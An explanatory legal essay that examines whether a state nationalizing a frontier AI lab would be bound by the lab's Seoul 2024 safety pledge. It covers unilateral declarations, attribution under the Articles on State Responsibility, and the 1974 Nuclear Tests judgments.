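# Could a state that takes over an AI lab be bound by the lab's safety pledge? The law of unilateral declarations

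## The question, the pledge and the argument to be tested

Most legal obligations between states come from treaties, which need at least two parties, or from custom, the settled practice that states accept as law. A state can also bind itself alone if its government publicly makes a promise and intends it to have legal force. Other states may then hold it to that promise, even though they signed nothing and gave nothing in return. Lawyers call such a promise a unilateral declaration. The best-known example is a set of French statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests, which the International Court of Justice treated as binding in 1974.

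In May 2024, at the time of a summit in Seoul, a group of companies that build the most capable AI systems publicly pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. A company's pledge is not a promise by any state. But suppose a government takes over one of these companies, so that it owns the laboratory and chooses which models to train, and it decides to train one whose risks exceed the thresholds. Does anyone abroad have a legal right to hold that government to the pledge?

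No court has decided such a case, but the rules on unilateral declarations are fairly settled. Whether they apply depends largely on what the government says and does after it takes over the lab.

### What a unilateral declaration is

Two United Nations bodies have shaped the rules. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides legal disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Companies and private persons cannot bring cases there. The International Law Commission (ILC) is a group of legal experts, elected by the UN General Assembly, who set down and develop international law. They cannot legislate, and their work has force mainly because courts and governments find it a sound account of the law. The ILC's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) distil the ICJ's judgments and the practice of states into ten principles with commentaries.

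The Guiding Principles cover only formal declarations that a state makes "with the intent to produce obligations" under international law. Such a declaration is binding as a matter of good faith, so other states may rely on it and require the declaring state to respect it. A government can bind itself in writing or aloud, in one speech or through several statements that add up to a commitment, and it can address a single state or the whole world. For example, on 31 July 1988 the King of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank in a public speech that nobody countersigned. The International Law Commission regarded the speech as addressed to the international community, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

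Each party to a treaty consents to the same text and can insist on changes before consenting. A unilateral declaration, by contrast, has one author and creates duties only for that author, unless another state clearly accepts duties of its own. Doubts about the declaration's scope also favour its author, under the rule of restrictive interpretation. The ICJ justified this rule on the ground that a state making such a declaration is limiting its own freedom of action.

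A unilateral declaration is harder to distinguish from a political commitment. Governments constantly make promises to each other in communiqués and joint statements, meaning to keep them but not intending them to be legally binding. A government that breaks a political commitment may lose trust and face protests, but no other state has a legal claim against it. The two can be worded almost identically. They differ in whether the government intends to be bound, which governments seldom announce. The International Law Commission acknowledged that it is often difficult to establish whether a state's obligation comes from the intent it expressed or from the expectations its conduct raised. Basing an obligation on expectations comes close to a separate rule, estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a representation that another state has relied on to its detriment.

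### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The pledge is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organizations signed up initially. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The question could therefore arise from a takeover outside the United States. More organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the web page where the UK government first published the pledge.

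The signatories undertook to publish, before the next AI summit in France, a safety framework focused on severe risks. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model and find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights from theft and helping users recognize AI-generated audio and images. The body of the pledge has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

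Under the first outcome, which takes up five of the eight paragraphs, the companies promise to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. They will assess a model across its life, including before deployment, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They will explain how they plan to keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them, and they will keep investing in their ability to do all this. This outcome includes the promise not to develop or deploy a model. The second outcome is accountability, which in practice means that each company assigns internal roles and resources for keeping the first five promises. The third is transparency towards outsiders. The companies will publish how they are carrying out the pledge, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the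 public benefit. They will also explain what part governments, academics and others play in checking their work.

Two features of the text matter for everything that follows. The first is who makes the promises. The governments announced that the organizations had agreed, but it is the organizations that "undertake" to act, and the two governments took on none of the eight paragraphs themselves. (They and other governments issued statements of their own at Seoul, which are separate documents.)

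The other feature is the label "voluntary commitments". In policy language, the phrase usually means that no law compels the company and no regulator will punish a breach. For a state, the word "voluntary" is less decisive than it looks, since every unilateral declaration is voluntary in the sense that nobody can force a government to make one. Still, if a government repeated the phrase in its own name, anyone who denied that it meant to create a legal obligation would have a good argument.

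The pledge also gives a role to each company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. That government may advise on the thresholds, test the models and receive details too sensitive to publish. If it took over the company, the company would be expected to inform and consult its own owner. Any outside check the home government had provided under the pledge would be gone, which is one reason other states might want a legal claim of their own.

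### How near a takeover is

A takeover here means a state's acquisition of ownership or full control of an AI company by any legal route. By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any of the country's frontier AI companies, but it had become a shareholder in many other businesses. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, counted 41 companies in which the federal government had acquired stakes during President Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money went into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In U.S. Steel, the government obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions.

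The idea of doing something similar with AI companies became public in June 2026, when Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading developers and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund instead of selling them. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the leading AI companies to hand over 5% of their equity each, as relayed in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration.

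None of this would amount to a takeover. A government with 5% of a company's shares does not control it, and even a golden share only lets it block certain decisions, not run the business. Trump drew the distinction in an interview TIME published on 1 October. According to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he answered no when asked whether he would nationalize the frontier laboratories, but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that". If anything, Anthropic has since moved further into private hands. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so a government that wanted the whole company would now also have to deal with public shareholders.

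Others want the state to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would at least let it block anything the other owners wanted. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argued for nationalizing the AI companies without compensation and proposed using the Defense Production Act to do it. That 1950 statute lets the president make companies put government orders first, but this falls short of ownership, so his plan would probably need new legislation.

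Opponents object to small government stakes as well as large ones. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) puts outright ownership ("hard" nationalization) in the same category as equity stakes or profit-sharing ("soft" nationalization). Thierer objects that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, when broad taxes or general regulation could meet the same concerns. Tech Times describes critics who also object that the government would be writing rules for companies it profits from. A Cato analyst told CBS News that Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, are likely to examine the administration's existing stakes in 2027.

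A full takeover in the United States therefore looks unlikely in the near term, judging by the President's own account, though his position on stakes has been too loose to rely on heavily. The legal question does not depend on how likely a takeover is. A government that did take over a laboratory would have to decide, possibly in a hurry, what to do about the laboratory's promises.

### What a government may do with the pledge

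After taking over the lab, the state may say nothing about the pledge and leave the old safety framework on the company's website. Or it may keep following the pledge in practice, running the same tests and observing the same thresholds, without ever stating that it must. The Guiding Principles deal only with formal declarations, so they cover neither course. But the International Law Commission noted in the preamble that informal conduct, including silence in certain situations, can bind a state where other states may reasonably rely on it.

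The government may also issue an endorsement, a statement that it approves of or supports a pledge that remains the company's. An example would be "The government welcomes the company's commitment not to deploy models above its risk thresholds." The British and South Korean governments came close to this in 2024 when they announced the pledge, although they had not taken over any of the signatories.

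A re-issue goes further than an endorsement because the government publishes the pledge, or its content, as a promise of the state. An example is "Our country will not deploy models above these risk thresholds." The legally important difference is that the state itself is making the promise. Real statements will not always fit clearly into one category. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the US President and six company executives signed on 29 September 2026, is hard to classify because a head of state put his name to promises that companies were making.

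### The argument for a binding obligation

Anyone who claims that the government is legally bound has to establish five things:

1. The state itself has spoken, and not only the company.
2. The state intended to be bound in law by what it said.
3. The person who spoke had authority to commit the state.
4. The terms of the promise are clear and specific.
5. The state has not validly withdrawn the promise.

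If all five premises hold, the state owes a legal duty to keep the promise, and the states to which it owes that duty may demand performance. The argument fails if any premise does, so each needs its own test. Even if the argument fails, a treaty, domestic law or estoppel might still restrain the state.

The last four premises come almost directly from the International Law Commission. To judge intention under Principle 3, the interpreter looks at the content of the declaration, the circumstances in which the state made it and the reactions of other states. The ICJ has more than once examined a public statement and found no sign that the state meant to assume a legal duty. Authority is usually the easiest premise to establish. Under Principle 4, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state by virtue of the office, and other representatives can do so within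 their own fields if the state has authorized them. A technology minister might therefore qualify. The chief executive of a nationalized laboratory would need such authorization, since running a state-owned company is not the same as representing the state abroad.

The fourth premise comes from Principle 7, which also contains the rule of restrictive interpretation. The commentary calls for particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee, as with a safety pledge to the world at large. The fifth premise rests on Principle 10, which allows a state to revoke a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends largely on any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

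None of the Commission's principles covers the first premise, because the Commission was writing about declarations that states were known to have made. Here, who made the declaration is in dispute. The government would settle the matter by re-issuing the pledge, but if it only endorsed the pledge, people could still argue about whose promise it was. A government that stays silent, or just continues the company's safety tests, has made no formal declaration, and another state that wanted to hold it to the pledge would have to show that the takeover had made the company's promise the government's own.

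## Why a takeover alone does not make the pledge the state's

If a state takes over a lab and says nothing about its safety pledge, another country might argue that the pledge came with the company, much as the buyer of a business may take on its unpaid bills. The rules of attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as a state's, support this argument less than one might expect.

### The pledge before the takeover

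When the companies signed the Seoul pledge, they created no international obligation for any state. Under the International Law Commission's Guiding Principles, every state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration, but the principles contain no similar rule for companies. The text announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments also separates the companies' promises from states' obligations. The companies are to set risk thresholds that align with relevant international agreements their home governments have joined, and those agreements already bind the governments, whatever a company promises.

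Still, one could argue that the pledge has a higher standing than a company's press release because two governments announced it at an international summit. The United Kingdom made a similar argument about an oil contract in the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952) and lost. In November 1932 Iran decided to cancel an oil concession, and the UK took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The Council appointed a rapporteur, who helped Iran and the UK-incorporated Anglo-Persian Oil Company reach a new concession, signed in April 1933. He sent the text to the Council, where the British and Iranian governments expressed satisfaction.

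Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, and the UK sued. The Court could hear the case only if it concerned a treaty or convention that Iran had accepted after September 1932, when Iran ratified its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The UK therefore argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract between Iran and the company and a treaty between the two governments.

The Court decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. It called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". The UK was not a party, so under the contract Iran could claim nothing from the UK and owed it nothing. In the League proceedings Iran had promised the UK only that it would negotiate with the company, and it had done so. The Council had the contract in its records, but that did not turn the contract's terms into treaty terms.

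The case for treating the Seoul pledge as an obligation between states is weaker still. In 1933 a government had at least signed the contract and made promises to the company, whereas no government took on any of the pledge's eight paragraphs. The British and South Korean announcement, like the rapporteur's report to the Council, gave a promise official publicity without adding parties to it. The comparison is limited, however, because the Court was deciding whether a contract was a treaty and did not consider unilateral declarations. The Court also remarked that the concession regulated no public matters directly concerning the two governments. A promise about severe risks from AI is much closer to a public matter, though its importance would not establish which state had made it.

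Levi Carneiro, one of the five dissenting judges, suggested in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro* that the word "conventions" in Iran's declaration could include agreements of international significance that representatives of the two governments had not signed. His reading depended on the declaration's wording, and even on his view, Iran itself had signed a contract.

### When a lab's acts count as the state's

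The International Law Commission set out the rules for when conduct counts as a state's own in *State responsibility* (2001), articles with commentaries usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. A state breaches international law when such conduct conflicts with one of its obligations. In the Tehran Hostages case, the International Court of Justice (1980) first asked how far the acts were imputable to Iran, then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations. The conduct of private persons and companies does not normally count as a state's. The Commission listed the exceptions and treated the list as complete, unless the state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee.

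Suppose the government dissolves the company and moves its staff and computers into a ministry. The laboratory is now part of a state organ, and under Article 4 anything it does in an official capacity is an act of the state, whether the work is research, regulation or selling subscriptions, and however junior the official in charge. The government could not avoid responsibility by passing a law saying the laboratory is not an organ if it in fact acts as one. Article 7 extends the rule to officials who disobey orders, so a training run they had been told not to start would still be the state's act.

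If the government keeps the company and only owns its shares, the company's conduct is harder to attribute to the state. In *State responsibility*, the Commission started from the principle that international law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, including when the owner is a state. A state-owned laboratory's conduct is therefore presumed not to be the state's. The principle does not apply where the corporate form is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion. That exception might cover a government that set up a shell company to train a model it had promised not to train.

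Two other articles can make a separate company's conduct the state's. Article 5 applies to bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and the size of the state's shareholding is not decisive. The Commission gave the example of a railway company with police powers. The company's use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales and purchases of rolling stock are not. Similarly, if a statute let a nationalized laboratory license other companies' models, its refusal of a licence would be an act of the state. Training its own next model would probably be a commercial activity. But the Commission accepted that what counts as governmental depends partly on a society's history and traditions, so training might count as governmental in a country that ran frontier AI as a branch of national defence.

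Article 8 applies to conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls, and any one of the three is enough. For a state-owned company, attribution depends on how the state has used its ownership. The Commission drew on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the 1979 revolution. In one case a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to a state where the state had used its control of the company specifically to achieve a particular result.

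Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In a 1986 case about the contra rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ required "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged violations took place, and heavy American funding did not meet that standard. The appeals chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an armed force. The Commission pointed out that the chamber was deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. The difference could matter if a government appointed the laboratory's directors and set its budget but left decisions about training to the staff. An express order to train the model would satisfy Article 8 without any argument about control.

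### Attributing an act and inheriting a promise

All these rules concern what a laboratory does. If the government orders a training run for a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, or carries out the run in a ministry, the run is an act of the state. But a foreign government that wants to complain must still identify the obligation that the state has breached.

Attributing the laboratory's acts to the state can make the state answerable for those that conflict with its existing obligations, but it does not make the company's earlier pledge one of those obligations. If a treaty required the state to notify its neighbours before training any such model, and the state's laboratory trained one without notifying them, they would have a straightforward complaint. If there were only the company's old pledge, the training run would still be an act of the state, but it would not breach any obligation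 of the state, however tightly the government controlled the laboratory.

The Commission's treatment of contracts in *State responsibility* supports this. When a state organ signs a contract and then breaks it, both are acts of the state, but the breach of contract is not in itself a breach of international law. There must be something more, such as a denial of justice when the other party sues in the state's courts. If a ministry can break its own contract without breaching international law, it is hard to see how merely departing from someone else's voluntary pledge would breach it.

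The signing in May 2024 does not count as the state's act either. Attribution normally depends on the actor's relationship to the state at the time of the conduct, and the laboratory was then a private company. Article 10 makes an exception for rebels who win a war. The state is responsible for what their movement did during the struggle, because the movement's organization has become the government. That reasoning does not apply to a nationalized laboratory, which becomes the government's property or one of its departments.

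The Commission also distinguished attribution from the power to make commitments. A state can be responsible for wrongful acts by many people, including local officials and police officers, but far fewer people can make a promise on its behalf. A laboratory director's announcement could therefore count as state conduct under Article 4 without binding the state.

Attribution would matter a great deal once the state had made a promise of its own. The Commission accepted that states can take on international obligations by a unilateral act, citing France's undertaking to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. If a government had re-issued the pledge in binding form, the attribution rules would help decide whether a later training run broke it. They would make it hard for the government to order the run through a company it owned and then blame the company.

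### Approving conduct and adopting it

Article 11 of *State responsibility* offers a better basis for treating the pledge as the state's, because it can apply to conduct that was not the state's when it took place. Such conduct becomes the state's if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it. The best-known example is the Tehran Hostages case.

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran. The attack lasted about three hours, and no Iranian police, soldiers or officials stepped in. The militants took the diplomatic and consular staff and two other Americans hostage. The International Court of Justice did not find enough evidence that any state body had assigned them the operation. Three days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had called on students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, but in the Court's view this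 was too general to authorize the seizure of an embassy. The Court held that his reported telephone call congratulating the militants that evening did not change the attack's unofficial character either.

The legal position changed when Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the American government, and other Iranian authorities complied with the policy and repeatedly endorsed it. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), in a passage the Commission quoted in *State responsibility*, the International Court of Justice said that this approval and the decision to perpetuate the situation turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of the Iranian state. The Court found that Iran had violated its obligations to the United States and must release the hostages immediately.

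Those obligations came from the Vienna Conventions of 1961 and 1963 on diplomatic and consular relations, not from Khomeini's announcement. The conventions already required Iran to protect the embassy, so Iran was responsible for failing to do so even while the militants were acting on their own. When Iran adopted the occupation, it became responsible for the occupation itself as well.

The Commission thought the judgment's words, such as "approval" and "endorsement", were sufficient in the context of that case, but it set a stricter test for Article 11. Governments often express approval of others' conduct without assuming responsibility for it, so a state must identify the conduct and make it its own. It must do so clearly and unequivocally, but it can do so by words or actions, and it can adopt only part of the conduct.

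The Commission's other main example is a dispute over lighthouses in the former Ottoman Empire. Crete, while still an autonomous territory of the empire, began to breach a concession agreement. Greece later acquired the island and continued the breach. An arbitral tribunal held Greece liable, partly because it had endorsed the breach as if it were a regular transaction. Adopting the breach did not establish what the concession required of Greece. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Administration of Lighthouses* shows that the validity of the concession's extension was a separate matter, which France and Greece agreed in 1931 to put to the ICJ's predecessor. That court upheld the extension, and the tribunal then dealt with the financial claims.

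One could argue that a government can adopt a promise in the same way, because signing a pledge is also conduct. Article 11 would then treat the state as having signed a list of voluntary company commitments, but it would not settle whether the signature bound the state. In *State responsibility*, the Commission wrote that Article 11 governs attribution only, and that the adopting state's own international obligations determine whether the conduct was wrongful. It noted that the original actor may have been a private party whose conduct international law did not regulate, a description that fits the companies at Seoul well.

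Article 11 therefore applies to promises only by analogy, but the analogy helps decide whose promise it is. A government that re-issues the pledge identifies the promise and makes it its own, as Article 11 requires for conduct. A statement that the government "welcomes" the company's commitments expresses only approval. A statement such as "The laboratory's safety commitments remain in force under public ownership" would fall in between. The government might mean that it has taken over the promise, or only that the company, which still exists, has not withdrawn it. The requirement of a clear and unequivocal adoption favours the second reading. Even a successful adoption would establish only that the declaration was the state's, and the other conditions for a binding declaration would still have to be met.

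### Silence and continued compliance

A government might follow the lab's pledge without ever stating that it is bound by it. Suppose that for three years after the takeover it keeps the safety framework online, publishes test results and holds back two models that exceeded the thresholds. Foreign governments notice, and one of them cuts back its own testing of the lab's models. The government that took over the lab then deploys a model above the thresholds and points out, correctly, that it never said it was bound.

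The foreign government could reply that three years of public compliance amounted to tacit adoption. This is the best argument for finding an obligation without a declaration, and it has some support in the International Law Commission's work. Under Article 11, a state's conduct can show that it has adopted something, and the preamble to the Guiding Principles leaves room for conduct or silence to bind a state. The Commission's commentary also refers, by analogy, to the 1962 Temple of Preah Vihear case, in which the ICJ held that Thailand had accepted a map placing the temple in Cambodia, largely because it had not objected to the map for decades.

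But the principles cover only formal declarations, so a claimant could not use them to argue that a practice amounts to a promise. It would have to rely on the less settled law about conduct. The Commission said only that whether conduct binds a state depends on the circumstances, and here they mostly favour the government. The government may have kept up the tests because they were prudent, because domestic law required them or because customers expected them. None of these motives implies a duty to other countries. Iran's decision to continue the embassy occupation was easier to interpret, since Iran was prolonging a wrong it already had a duty to end.

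It is also doubtful how far other states could reasonably rely on the practice. The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments lets the companies change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. A foreign government that treated the existing thresholds as permanent would have overlooked that provision. A government that wants other states to rely on it can say so, as Egypt did in 1957 after nationalizing the Suez Canal. If a laboratory's new owner makes no such statement, its silence is at least some evidence that it wants to remain unbound.

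The comparison with Preah Vihear is weak for a similar reason. Thailand had received a map that showed a boundary, and it had good reason to object if it disagreed. A government that takes over a laboratory has received no comparable claim from another state. That might change if a foreign ministry wrote to say that it regarded the thresholds as binding on the new owner and was reducing its own testing as a result. If the government didn't reply and kept publishing test results, its silence would be much harder to explain away. The foreign state would then have a serious argument, but one based more on its own reliance, and so on something close to estoppel, than on any promise the government had made.

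## The Nuclear Tests judgments of 1974

If a government promises in its own name to observe the lab's thresholds, other states do not need to argue from its silence. They can invoke the rule on unilateral declarations, which the International Court of Justice stated in 1974 in two cases about French nuclear testing. The rule has a forerunner whose meaning lawyers still dispute.

### The Ihlen Declaration

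In 1919 Denmark asked Norway to accept its plans for Greenland. The Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, answered orally that his government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". On 10 July 1931 Norway nevertheless proclaimed that it had occupied parts of Eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the court declared the occupation unlawful and invalid, partly on the ground that a foreign minister's reply to another government, on a matter within his responsibility, binds his country.

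It is doubtful whether Ihlen's reply was a unilateral act, because Denmark had offered not to object to Norwegian sovereignty over Spitsbergen. The international lawyer Thomas Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, thought that this link had influenced the court, as had the projects that Denmark later began in Greenland in reliance on the reply. Judge Anzilotti, who dissented in 1933, described the Danish request and the Norwegian response as the only agreement between the two countries on the question, "assuming, of course, that there was an agreement". The International Law Commission used the reply as an example in 2006 but noted that its classification was controversial. If the reply was half of an exchange, it resembles an oral treaty, and the case is a poor precedent for a promise that a state makes alone and for nothing in return.

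### The claims against France

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, according to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). The main site was Mururoa atoll in French Polynesia, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand complained of radioactive fallout on their territory. France answered that the amounts were negligible and that its tests broke no rule of international law. In January 1973 Australia asked France for a formal assurance that the tests would stop. France did not give one, and both countries sued on 9 May 1973.

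Australia asked the International Court of Justice to declare that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific would be inconsistent with international law, and to order France not to carry out any more. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), New Zealand asked only for a declaration that tests causing fallout violated its rights and that further tests would do so too.

France told the Court in writing that the judges manifestly had no jurisdiction, and it appointed no representative and filed no arguments in either case. In June 1973 the Court indicated interim measures under which France was to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the cases were pending. France then held two more series of atmospheric tests, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. Meanwhile, the Court had told the parties to argue first about its jurisdiction and whether the claims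 were admissible, and it heard the two countries on those points in July 1974.

### What France said

The French government began talking about moving its tests underground shortly before the hearings. Across the two judgments, the International Court of Justice considered seven statements, all from 1974.

| Date | Speaker and form | What France said |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Office of the President, press communiqué | After the summer's tests France "will be in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions" |
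| 10 June | French Embassy in Wellington, diplomatic note to New Zealand | The coming atmospheric tests "will, in the normal course of events, be the last of this type" |
| 1 July | President, letter to New Zealand's prime minister | The announcement "that we are going over to underground tests" contains "a new element" |
| 25 July | President, press conference | He had already made clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last" |
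| 16 August | Defence minister, television interview | The government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 25 September | Foreign minister, speech to the UN General Assembly | France can now continue its programme underground, and "we have taken steps to do so as early as next year" |
| 11 October | Defence minister, press conference | There will be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and France is ready to test underground |

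Most of the French wording is guarded. A country that is "in a position to" test underground can still test in the atmosphere, and New Zealand regarded the phrase "in the normal course of events" as an escape clause. At the October press conference, the defence minister agreed when someone remarked that he had left the phrase out. The Court concluded from this exchange and the President's words of 25 July that any qualification the phrase had implied no longer applied to France's position.

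Neither applicant believed it had received a promise. On 4 July the Australian attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Court that nobody could read the June communiqué as "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking". After the French foreign minister's UN speech, Murphy told the Australian Senate that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. New Zealand's prime minister, Bill Rowling, made the same complaint on 1 November and added that the dispute would last until his government had an assurance that such testing was "finished for good".

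### The reasoning

The International Court of Justice delivered both judgments on 20 December 1974, with almost identical reasoning. In the Australian case, it stated the law in paragraphs 43 to 46 and applied it to France in paragraphs 47 to 51.

In paragraph 43, the Court set out the rule that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends it to. The state need not be negotiating with anyone. No other state has to give something in return, accept the declaration or even react to it, since such a requirement would be inconsistent with the unilateral nature of the act. The Court called the rule "well recognized" but cited no earlier case for it, not even *Eastern Greenland*.

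The Court then narrowed the rule in paragraph 44, saying that a state's intention must be found by interpreting its act and that the interpretation should be restrictive. In paragraph 45 it said that the form of the statement was unimportant, quoting its earlier remark in the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case that what matters is whether the language reveals a clear intention.

In paragraph 46 the Court based the binding force of a declaration on good faith, the same principle that obliges states to keep their treaties. It did not make proof of reliance a condition of other states' right to insist on the promise.

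Australia did not regard the French statements as a commitment. The Court answered in paragraph 48 that it had to form its own view of what the author of a declaration meant, and could not be bound by the view of another state that was "in no way a party to the text". It could therefore find a promise in Australia's favour despite Australia's scepticism.

The President's statements mattered most, because a head of state's public communications are acts of the state in its international relations. In paragraph 49 the Court held that his words and those of the ministers acting under his authority "constitute a whole". The International Law Commission's view that several statements can together form a commitment comes from this holding.

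In paragraph 50, the Court held that France's statements could bind it even though France had made them outside the courtroom and to the world at large. The Court presumed that they referred to the tests at issue in the lawsuit, although France was boycotting the proceedings. In paragraph 51, it held that France must have expected other states to take note of its announcement and rely on it. Because the statements had a clear purpose and France had addressed them to the international community, they amounted to a legal undertaking. France insisted that its tests had always been lawful, but this did not change the result, because a state can promise to give up something it is entitled to do.

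The Court refused to read an implied "arbitrary power of reconsideration" into France's undertaking, so France could not simply change its mind. But the extent of France's obligation depended on the words it had used in public.

The weak point in the Court's reasoning is the restrictive interpretation it had called for in paragraph 44. None of the statements, as the Court quoted or summarized them, contained a word such as "undertake" or "commit". A strict reader could have taken the October statement as a plan for 1975 only. The same reader might have taken the President's remark of 25 July as an account of what his ministers knew, since he went on to say that the members of his government were "completely informed of our intentions". The Court did not discuss these readings. If restrictive interpretation had any effect, it limited the scope of the promise. France had spoken only about atmospheric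 tests, so it remained free to test underground, although New Zealand opposed all nuclear testing.

### The result and the dissent

The Court decided, by nine votes to six in each case, that the claims no longer had any object. Australia and New Zealand had wanted the atmospheric tests to end, and France was now legally obliged to hold no more of them in the South Pacific, so the majority saw nothing left to decide. The Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, or even whether it had jurisdiction. It awarded no damages because neither country had claimed any.

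The majority declined to assume that France would break its word. But if the basis of the judgment "were to be affected", Australia and New Zealand could ask the Court to examine the situation, as New Zealand did in 1995. France had withdrawn in January 1974 from the 1928 treaty on which both countries had mainly based the Court's jurisdiction, but the Court held that this would not by itself prevent such a request.

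Four of the six judges in the minority in the Australian case, Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga and Waldock, wrote a *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (1974) accusing the majority of rewriting Australia's claim. Australia had said it was mainly asking the Court to declare the tests illegal. It had offered to drop its request for an order if France agreed to treat such a declaration as sufficient reason to stop. The four judges argued that a court may interpret a party's request, but may not remove the main part of it and then find that the party has been satisfied.

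The four judges' argument has practical force because France had carried out 12 tests in 1973 and 1974, after Australia sued. A promise about later years could not settle whether those tests had been lawful, and Australia had left open the possibility of claiming compensation for them. The judges also thought that a unilateral undertaking based on "somewhat divergent" declarations gave Australia less security than a ruling that atmospheric tests broke a general rule of law.

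The dissenting judges also objected to the procedure. The Court had told Australia to argue only about jurisdiction and admissibility, then decided the case on the effect of the French statements, which Australia had mentioned only in passing. France did not know that the Court was considering whether to hold it to a new obligation. The majority imposed that obligation without first establishing jurisdiction over France, relying on an "inherent jurisdiction" to keep the Court's own proceedings in order. Onyeama and colleagues replied that if this power allowed the Court to find that France must stop testing, it should also have allowed the Court to declare further tests unlawful.

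In explaining why Australia's claim was still live, the four judges did not deny that a state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration, nor did they argue that France had not intended to do so. Their dissent is a serious criticism of how the Court disposed of the case, but it leaves the rule in paragraph 43 largely untouched.

### The charge of avoidance

The most damaging criticism of the judgments is that the Court wanted to avoid ruling on the merits, so it found France legally bound by statements that France had not meant to be binding. This criticism makes one claim about the Court's motives and another about France's intentions, and the evidence for each is different.

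Franck was fairly blunt about the Court's motives, calling the outcome a "judicial avoidance of confrontation" with France and, indirectly, with China, which was also testing in the atmosphere. Either government might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling. He also pointed out that the applicants might have lost on the merits, since a majority might have found no customary rule against the tests or too little proof of injury. But he did not regard the rule as a mere pretext. He compared the case to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 decision in which the US Supreme Court declined to give an office-seeker his commission and, in doing so, established that courts can review the acts of the legislature and the executive.

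Franck welcomed the rule. He argued that governments with nuclear weapons need to be able to believe each other's signals, and that making solemn statements binding reduces the danger of miscalculation. He would have gone further than the Court on intention. He thought that when an authorized official expressly commits the state to a course of conduct, the state should be bound if other interested states could reasonably take the statement as a commitment. That test is hard to reconcile with the facts of 1974, because Australia and New Zealand, the two most interested states, had both announced that they did not take the French statements that way. They may have said so partly to keep their lawsuits alive.

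The lack of reliance troubled Franck more. Lawyers in the English and American tradition expect a promise to become binding when someone gives something in return or acts on it. Australia and New Zealand had done neither. They carried on suing, so only the Court had acted on the French statements, by dropping the cases. Franck asked whether a government whose promise binds as soon as it is made can take it back before anyone has relied on it. The Court had ruled out only an arbitrary change of mind.

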